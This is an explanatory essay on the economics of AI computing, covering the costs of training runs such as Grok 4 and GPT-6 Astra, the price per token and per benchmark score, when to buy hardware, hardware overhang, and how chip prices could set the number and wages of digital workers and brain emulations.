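The value per chip includes its share of the server and network. The factor of 0.32 assumes that old chips lose value as fast as new ones improve, and that new chips provide 38% more computing per dollar each year. If chips improved by 49% a year, the factor would be 0.40 and the hardware cost would be 24% higher. The method works less well in a shortage like the one in 2026, when old chips kept much of their value but owners who used them for training gave up high rental income.

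The table puts these estimates beside a later one for Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025.

| Item | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | $30 million | final run |
| GPT-4 (2023) | $40 million | final run |
| GPT-4, all development | $90 million | hardware for experiments and the final run |
| GPT-4, hardware purchase | $800 million | buying the whole cluster |
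| Grok 4 (2025) | $490 million | final run |
| Forecast for the start of 2027 | about $1 billion | most expensive publicly announced final run |

Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's cost at $490 million by multiplying 246 million H100-hours by about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, gave the same figure. But both use the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI inferred partly from vague public statements by xAI.

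Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4's training took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To do that in 246 million H100-hours, each chip would have to run at 57% of its FP16 peak, which is high for a large cluster. The run may have used FP8 for part of the work, or one of the estimates may be wrong. At FP16 and 40% utilisation, the same computation would take about 350 million hours and cost roughly $700 million.

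The cost of the most expensive known training run grew about 12-fold in the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or 2.9-fold a year. It then seems to have levelled off. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database and found that by July 2026 it still cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4. But developers rarely publish enough information to estimate a run's cost, so the most expensive one may be missing from the database.

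Estimates of training computing are also missing for about half of the notable models in Our World in Data's database, including many of the newest. The largest known run in the database is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than twice the figure for Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, while the long-run trend would have given a sixfold increase over that period. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, training GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $920 million, close to Cottier and colleagues' forecast for the start of 2027. It would have cost less if OpenAI used newer chips on cheap long-term contracts.

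### Costs beyond the chip and the final run

AI chips made up 44% of the cost of the average training run in the 2024 study. The rest of the server accounted for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. If chip prices halved and nothing else changed, the run would cost 22% less. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

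Developing a model also takes researchers and experiments. For four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29–49% of total development costs, including their company shares. They assumed that development used 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as the final training run. The upper half of that range now looks more realistic. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws on the stock-market filings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, implies that total computing costs are more than twice those of the final run.

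Testing new training methods has become more expensive even though chips have become cheaper. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to training methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 adopted. The computing used to test a typical new method grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of a test almost doubled every year. The true cost is higher because Barnett counted only published experiments. A few expensive papers can't explain the trend alone.

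### The cost of a million tokens

Once a model is trained, its developer pays for every token it reads or writes. If an operator rents the chips, the hardware cost is:

**cost per million tokens = rent per hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)**

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at FP8, can run on an H100 that rents for $2.95 an hour. Memory bandwidth limits a single user to 48 tokens a second, or about 173,000 an hour, at a cost of $17 per million tokens. If the operator serves 40 users at once and each gets 25 tokens a second, the chip generates 1,000 tokens a second, or 3.6 million an hour, and the cost falls to $0.82 per million. If there are enough users only half the time, the cost rises to $1.64 per million.

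The number of users and their speed are assumptions, but they show how much the cost depends on how the operator runs the chip. Sharing the chip among users cut the cost 21-fold, about as much as a decade of hardware progress at 35% a year. Sharing also slows each user's answers, so a low cost per token is useful only if the speed is acceptable. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* therefore measures how many tokens each chip delivers at a target response time and the cost of a million tokens at a usable speed.

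The cost of a token is proportional to the chip's rent. At November's rents, a B200 cost 3.2 times as much per hour as an H100, so it had to generate 3.2 times as many tokens per hour to match the H100's cost per token. Its memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high, but it has 110 gigabytes left after loading this model, compared with 10 on the H100, so it can hold many more conversations at once. It could easily be the cheaper chip for long conversations, even though it costs more per unit of bandwidth.

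### How fast the price of a fixed score fell

A token from a better model is worth more, so the price per token is a poor measure of what customers get for their money. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measured the price of reaching a given score on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software).

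For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on the benchmark by the lowest available token prices, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted a hedonic equation like those for microprocessor prices, with the benchmark score in place of chip performance, to estimate how fast the price of a given score fell. They transformed the scores to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder. They left out of the main analysis any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a customer would have no reason to choose it.

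| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | After removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | too few models | – |

The fourth column covers models whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies compete to run these models, so prices should stay close to the cost of computing. Gundlach and colleagues used these models to separate technical progress from falling profit margins. They then divided out the improvement in hardware, which left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms.

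Their hardware correction is slightly too large. They cite Rahman's Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar grows by 30% a year, but treat it as a 30% annual fall in price, which would mean 43% growth in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.30 instead of 1.43 raises the remaining gain to about 3.5-fold on GPQA-Diamond and 3.6-fold on the mathematics test. With either correction, cheaper hardware explains about a sixth to a quarter of the price decline for open models.

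The choice of models matters more. Across all 72 open-weight data points for GPQA-Diamond, including models that earlier ones had beaten, the price of a fixed score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware gain alone. The paper suggests that developers built many of these models for other purposes, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the threefold figure describes the best value on the market and is a poor guide to the average model. The software result is weaker still, because its interval includes no progress.

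Prices also fell at very different rates for different levels of ability. The price fell about 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Epoch AI found an even wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the milestone. It used prices per token, which don't reflect the extra tokens that newer models use to reason through a problem. Its analysis also starts in 2023, when the market was new and prices were falling from a high level.

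### Why running the benchmarks didn't get cheaper

Over the same period, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified was roughly constant, though some models cost thousands of dollars to test. The cost for the best-scoring model at any time rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case in late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

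These findings are compatible because developers and users spent the savings on better results. Newer models are often larger, and they write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of a given result falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computing, the best available result costs ten times as much as before.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in scores came with higher spending. Holding the cost of running the benchmark constant cut the rate of progress among the best-value models by about half on GPQA-Diamond, but by only 15–20% on the other two benchmarks. One possible reason for the smaller slowdown is that developers improved models' mathematics and programming through extra training, which doesn't by itself make each answer more expensive.

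### Token prices in late 2026

Token prices kept falling in late 2026 even though chip rents rose. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell 39% from October to November, while customers bought 79% more tokens and spent 8% more. Over the same month, neocloud rents rose 4.4% for the A100, 6.7% for the H100 and 10.9% for the B200.

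The average price could have fallen without any price cuts, although EconoTimes interprets the fall as a sign of stronger price competition. The average weights each model's price by the number of tokens sold. If every model kept its October price and all the additional tokens came from models costing about a tenth of the average, the average price would fall by about 39% and spending would rise by 8–9%, which matches the reported figures. Usage did rise for two cheap, fast models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The article names no source for its data, so readers cannot separate the effect of price cuts from that of a change in which models were used.

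Customers have good reason to switch from flagship to mid-tier models. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, estimates that mid-tier models offer 90% of the capability at a sixth of the cost. A company that switches its routine work cuts that part of its bill by about 83%, regardless of chip prices.

Higher hardware rents also raise AI developers' costs. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that computing took 58% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48% in the second. Revenue rose 46%, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, but spending on computing rose about 78%, to $9.9 billion. Of that, $5.0 billion was for short-term commitments, which Anthropic said cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts.

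Short-term prices probably explain only part of the increase. For them to account for all of it, short-term computing would have to cost about 55% more than the same computing under a long contract, even if Anthropic had paid no such premium in the second quarter. The bill covers training as well as serving customers, so Anthropic may also have been training larger models or adding capacity ahead of demand. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models.

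### Whether to buy now or wait

When computing keeps getting cheaper, a long calculation can finish sooner if it starts later. Suppose a job would take T years on the hardware that a fixed budget buys today. If the buyer waits t years while computing per dollar grows at a logarithmic rate g, the job finishes after:

**t + T × e^(−gt) years**

The first term grows with the wait, and the second shrinks because the hardware is faster. The total is smallest when one more day of waiting shortens the job by exactly one day, which gives:

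**best wait = ln(g × T) ÷ g**

If g × T is less than 1, the best wait is negative and the buyer should start at once. Otherwise, the job takes 1 ÷ g years after the best wait, so nobody should start a job that will take longer.

| Yearly change in the price of computing | Longest job worth starting now | Best wait for a ten-year job | Total time, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 24% (H100 to B200 at FP16) | 3.7 years | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
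| Falls 30% | 2.8 years | 3.6 years | 6.4 years |
| Falls 33% (Epoch AI's series) | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| Constant or rising | any length | none | 10 years |

Waiting helps little for jobs just over the limit. When prices fall 30% a year, a four-year job finishes soonest if it starts after a one-year wait, but only ten weeks sooner than if it started immediately.

AI training runs last months, so a laboratory has no reason to wait just because chip prices are falling. Chips also improve in steps. A new generation with 1.7 times the performance per dollar shortens a six-month run by about two and a half months, so waiting makes sense only if the new chips will arrive in less time than that.

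Larger budgets and better algorithms make the longest training run worth starting much shorter. If a laboratory's training computing grows fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, the same job gets 15 times faster each year. The longest run worth starting is then 1 ÷ ln 15 years, or about four and a half months. If runs started at three months and lengthened by 53% a year, the past trend, they would pass that limit within a year. Laboratories can extend the limit by adding chips or improving the method during a run, but longer runs are unlikely to keep accounting for a third of the growth in training computing.

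The formula assumes the buyer only wants to finish as early as possible. A buyer who cares about cost has to compare the saving from waiting with the value of having the result sooner. If prices fall 30% a year, waiting a year would save $147 million on a run that costs $490 million today. For a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, a year's delay to its next model could easily cost far more.

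A laboratory that waits to rent hardware while prices are rising starts later and pays more. The midpoint of H100 contract rents rose 41% between October 2025 and April 2026, so a laboratory that put off a $490 million rental for those six months would have paid about $690 million. A laboratory that expects rents to rise also has a reason to sign a long contract early, although it will overpay if rents fall.

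### Whether cheaper computing lowers total spending

Cheaper computing lowers the cost of a task that doesn't change. A company that was satisfied with a 2024 model's answers can now buy answers of the same quality for a fraction of the price.

Total spending has nevertheless risen. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, spending on chips would have grown by about 68% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.68). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023.

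Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a classic Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find many new uses for cheaper steam power. Spending also rises when prices fall if demand responds strongly enough. If the price falls by 39%, buyers have to use 64% more for spending to stay the same (1 ÷ 0.61 = 1.64). In November they bought 79% more tokens, so spending rose.

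But falling prices didn't necessarily cause the rise in use. Demand for AI was already growing because the models were improving, and spending on tokens had risen 40% in October. The rental market offers better evidence that factors other than price were involved, since Anthropic's computing bill rose 78% in a single quarter of 2026, a year when rents were rising. Under a Jevons effect alone, higher prices would reduce use, so most of that increase must have come from stronger demand or from plans for larger models.

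Cheaper hardware probably still raises spending in the long run by making better models affordable. Without the 8.5-fold gain in computing per dollar since 2020, today's largest training runs would cost billions of dollars, and fewer companies would attempt them. The models from those runs attract customers, whose payments finance more chips. This effect is slower than a response to lower prices, and its size can't be measured from the available totals.

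AI developers' spending on computing can't outgrow their revenue indefinitely. OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to Epoch AI. That was less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on computing. Investors can cover such a gap for some years, but if they stopped, budgets would grow only as fast as revenue.

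## How hardware prices would set the number and pay of digital workers

AI developers' revenue would have far more room to grow if their programs could do whole jobs, because employers spend much more on wages than on software. A digital worker is a program that can do a person's job, whether it is an AI or a brain emulation. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so the number of workers depends on the hardware that runs them:

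**copies = budget × FLOP/s per dollar ÷ (FLOP/s per copy at human speed × speed)**

Suppose a digital worker needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At the B200's price and full FP16 speed, $1 billion buys hardware for 56 copies at human speed, or for one copy at 56 times human speed. If the software for such a worker arrived only after hardware had become a thousand times cheaper, the same budget would run 56,000 copies on the first day.

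### Whether hardware or software arrives last

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation where there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when the software is ready. If the software is ready before the hardware is, the earliest systems are expensive and therefore rare.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) applies this idea to forecasts like Moravec's, in which cheap hardware soon leads to human-level AI. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises the argument. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its makers can afford. They can run more copies only as hardware improves, so the effects grow at about the pace of Moore's law. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps getting cheaper until the software is ready, and the first AI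 can immediately run in many copies or at high speed. Someone who expects software to be the bottleneck should therefore expect a late but sudden change, and Shulman and Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late and gradual one.

Modern AI weakens the first half of this argument, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. If GPT-6 Astra's training run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP lasted three months, its hardware sustained about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is enough to run about 120,000 workers at Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A developer could therefore run many copies on the first day, even if late software had not created a hardware overhang. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly forecasts that automated AI researchers will outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after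 they become possible. The number of copies would be much smaller if the first human-level system needed a lot of computing for each answer, as o3 did on ARC-AGI.

Some people cite the overhang as a reason not to slow AI development. They reason that if the smartest AIs always use most of the world's hardware, no overhang can build up and progress stays gradual. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, replies that intelligence probably has thresholds, so a small improvement could have large effects. Better algorithms also weaken the argument, because if they halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, the same chips can run nearly three times as many copies of an AI with that ability a year later.

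### Copies per million dollars

An overhang can also occur with emulations if scanning or neuroscience lags behind hardware. Sandberg's 2014 model measured it as the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the first one arrives. He chose $1 million because an emulation starts to compete with human workers at about that price. Spread over three years of constant running, $1 million comes to $38 an hour before electricity.

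| Last requirement met | Share of successful runs, Koh and Magee's prices | Share, Nordhaus's prices | Copies per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | 32% | 0.001 to 1 |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | very wide range |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | very wide range |

The range for hardware follows from the model's assumptions, because the first emulation in these runs costs exactly what the project can afford, which is between $1 million and $1 billion.

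When neuroscience or scanning comes last, the results have an enormous upper tail. The densest half of the scenarios stay below 1,000 copies, but the top quarter reach several billion and the top tenth reach 10¹⁶. The largest numbers occur when the brain is simpler than expected and the breakthrough comes after computing has been getting cheaper for decades. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them. If each of 10¹⁶ emulations used one watt, they would need thousands of times the world's current electricity production. The model ignores energy costs, so its upper tail is poor evidence about how large an overhang could be.

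The chance of an overhang also depends heavily on the price data. Hardware is ready before some other requirement in 43% of successful runs with one price series and 68% with the other.

Whether hardware, neuroscience or scanning is the last requirement to be met also affects how much warning people get and how many different brains are copied. If hardware is last, researchers will probably emulate smaller animals first, then wait for a computer powerful enough to emulate a human. If neuroscience is last, the breakthrough could come suddenly after years of little apparent progress. If scanning is last, employers might make huge numbers of copies from only a few brains.

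### The hourly cost of a digital worker

The table gives the cost of a worker at the late-November H100 rent of $2.95 an hour, assuming full FP16 speed. The dates depend on the assumption that the rent for a given amount of arithmetic falls as fast as FP16 speed per dollar grows, which is 31–43% a year.

| FLOP/s needed | H100s | Cost per hour | Price fall needed for $100 an hour | Date on trend |
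|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith's central estimate) | 1 | $3 | none | already reached |
| 10¹⁸ (spiking-network emulation) | 1,000 | $3,000 | 30-fold | 2036–2039 |
| 10²² (electrophysiology) | 10 million | $30 million | 300,000-fold | 2062–2073 |

The first row still holds under more realistic assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI runs its models at 5–30% utilisation, which would raise the cost to $10–60 an hour.

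The second row is too optimistic. Holding a spiking-network emulation in memory takes 100,000 H100s, which cost $295,000 an hour. That price has to fall about 3,000-fold, which would take until 2049–2056 even if memory became cheaper as fast as arithmetic.

Conventional chips cannot meet the dates in the third row. Even at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, the electricity alone would cost about $3,400 an hour. If the limit is one standard deviation better than their central estimate, it would cost about $700 an hour. An emulation at this level could cost $100 an hour only with much cheaper electricity, a different kind of computer, or a simpler model of the brain.

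FLOP/s may be the wrong way to count AI workers, because an AI doesn't have to do what a brain does. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) compared tokens instead, and estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. By that measure, its output equalled that of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

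Combining the methods gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per worker gives only about 100,000. The larger estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware for running models was equivalent to 480,000 H100s. Each H100 would support about 15 digital workers. At the November H100 rent, a day's work by one digital worker costs about $5 at the median, with an interval from 11 cents to $85.

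### Speed and the memory floor

Robin Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. An emulation at ten times human speed would cost about ten times as much per hour but do ten times as much work, so owners could choose between many slow workers and a few fast ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a similar trade-off for AI. It projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will be able to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed using 6% of its computing, which is equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed.

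Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation could stay proportional to its speed up to a million times human speed. In *Scales*, a chapter of his book on emulations, he starts from a neuron's typical reaction time of 20 milliseconds. The fastest electronic circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If a program needs 10,000 switching cycles to calculate whether a neuron fires, it can still run a million times faster than the brain.

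Communication delays make this hard to achieve. At a million times human speed, a simulated millisecond lasts one nanosecond, and a signal at half the speed of light travels only 15 centimetres in that time. A spiking-network emulation on today's chips would fill a large building. Hanson's estimate therefore requires far more compact hardware than is available now, and enough cooling to run it.

A slower emulation still needs all its memory, so slowing down is worthwhile only until memory becomes the main cost, as Grace explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015). Using the hardware prices of the time, Hanson put that point at about one ten-billionth (10⁻¹⁰) of human speed, with a range from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

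On current AI chips, the floor is much higher. The 100,000 H100s needed to hold a spiking-network emulation could in principle run it at 100 times human speed, so running it more slowly would save almost nothing except electricity. An electrophysiological emulation would reach the floor at about one-eightieth of human speed. Disks could hold a nearly frozen emulation much more cheaply, but a useful worker needs its memory close to the processor.

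### How copying could push wages down

Hanson first made his argument about wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough, after repaying a loan for its hardware, to consider its life worth living. As long as wages stay above that minimum, she agrees to more copies. Even if most emulated lawyers refuse, a few willing ones can fill the market and push the wage down to the lowest that any of them will accept.

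In an interview with Gizmodo, he broke the wage into parts:

**wage = hardware rent and running costs + training cost ÷ number of trained copies + the payoff needed to attract a second competitor**

Training adds little to the hourly cost of an emulation when many copies share the expense. If teaching one emulation a job costs $1 million and a thousand copies each work for 10,000 hours, training adds ten cents an hour. Scarce talent also loses most of its pay premium, because an employer can copy the best worker as easily as an average one.

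In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He assumes about 1,000 scanned people would compete for jobs. He also expects energy and cooling to cost about as much as the hardware, because emulations would run on reversible chips. Today, electricity for an H100 costs about seven cents an hour, or 2% of the chip's rental price.

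Hanson's argument, as quoted by Econlib, assumes that enough emulations are willing to be copied and that they haven't organised to avoid competing. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), objected that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics who are content to serve. His objection casts doubt on Hanson's description of emulation society, but such workers would make low wages more likely.

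### If hardware is scarce

Chips can stay scarce even if digital workers are cheap to copy. If an H100 could do work worth $100 an hour, employers would compete to rent it, and the rent would rise well above $3 an hour. Wages would still move towards the cost of hardware, but at first much of the adjustment could come from higher rents.

JPMorgan expects chipmakers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027. If each matched a B200 at full speed, they could run 52 million digital workers at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, 52,000 at 10¹⁸, or five at 10²². The world has more than three billion human workers. If the computing power sold kept growing 2.5-fold a year, one year's sales could run that many digital workers after about five years at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or about twelve years at 10¹⁸. Shortages of power and money could easily lengthen both periods.

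Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computing can do all work and grows without limit. Wages converge to the value of the computing needed to replace each worker:

**wage = output per unit of computing × computing needed to do the worker's job**

People keep earning because their work frees computing for other uses. In this model, average wages end up higher than before human-level AI, although labour's share of total income falls towards zero because computing keeps growing.

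Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic because he includes resources that investment can't expand, such as land. He starts with a standard production function, in which A is technology, L is labour, K is capital, and a and b are constants:

**wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b**

For example, suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI increases the supply of labour tenfold and capital stays the same, wages fall by 60%. They don't fall if capital also grows tenfold, or if technology improves 2.5-fold. Barnett expects innovation to support wages for some time, but thinks it will eventually slow and leave land and energy as the limits. He guesses, without deriving it from the model, that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years.

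The disagreement is mainly about whether computing can keep expanding without using up something people need. If data centres compete with farms for land and energy, a wage that buys plenty of computing may still not buy enough food. Both results concern only wages, and people could also live on investments or government payments.

Some work may take longer to automate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the price of measurable work will fall towards the cost of computing, while people who can check results or accept liability for them will remain scarce. This limit applies less to emulations, because a copy of an experienced checker could also check results.

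### Regulation and limits on copying

Governments could restrict copying or tax it. If hardware costs $3 an hour and a government adds a tax of $20 an hour, digital workers can't profitably charge less than $23 an hour there. Employers could then send remote work to a country without the tax. Hanson thinks limiting copies would require strong global coordination and surveillance, which would be hard to manage. In 1994 he preferred taxing emulations to delaying or segregating them.

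Enforcement would be easier if each copy needed more hardware. A government would struggle to find a worker that runs on one chip. An emulation that fills 100,000 chips needs a large data centre, and officials could count such data centres much more easily.

The owners of the programs might choose to limit copying. Hanson suggested that copies of the same person could agree on how many of them to make, in order to keep their price up. This works only if customers have no good substitute. If scanning comes late and only a few brains have been scanned, a small group could charge far more than the cost of hardware, but this would be much harder with 1,000 competing originals. Similarly, an AI company can charge a large margin while it has the only capable model, but not once open-weight models compete with it.

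### Competition between emulations and AI

Hanson's forecast assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrive. AI agents already handle long software tasks, and a human emulation is probably decades away, so emulations would probably enter a labour market with capable AI workers.

Whole-brain emulations would be far more expensive to run than AI workers. At the H100 rental price, the 20,000 GPUs in Schons's simplest case would cost $59,000 an hour. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 could do some tasks for $1 to $10 that would take a software engineer an hour, at a cost of $50 to $100. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the same 20,000 chips could run about 290,000 AI workers on tasks within their abilities.

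The gap exists partly because an emulation has to copy how the brain works, including processes that don't help with the job, which AI developers can leave out. Engineers might narrow the gap by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. Carlsmith's estimate suggests that such a network could need a thousandth of the computing of a spiking-network emulation. But the smaller network would be much closer to an ordinary AI, and it might not preserve how the person learns and changes over months or years.

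Cost matters less when the customer wants an emulation of a particular person. Someone might pay a great deal to continue their own life, or to consult an expert whose judgement they trust. These uses could support some emulations, but not the large, low-paid workforce that Hanson describes.

### How many digital minds there could be

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. Its 95% interval covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller bases one estimate on likely demand for each use and another on the supply and efficiency of AI chips. Together they give a range from millions to tens of billions.

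In this forecast, Shiller looks for digital minds with traits such as consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. They don't have to be conscious or able to do a whole job. He mostly counts minds by their relationships with users, so one model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. In the median case, most digital minds are companions, personal assistants and game characters. Replacements for office workers matter more in the unlikely scenarios with very large totals.

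Shiller concludes that computing probably won't be the main limit on the number of digital minds, and that the number will depend more on demand. The chip forecasts are consistent with this for efficient AI. At 15 workers per chip, the 23.3 million AI chips expected to ship in 2027 could run about 350 million workers. But if each had a B200's memory, those chips could hold only about 520 spiking-network emulations in total.
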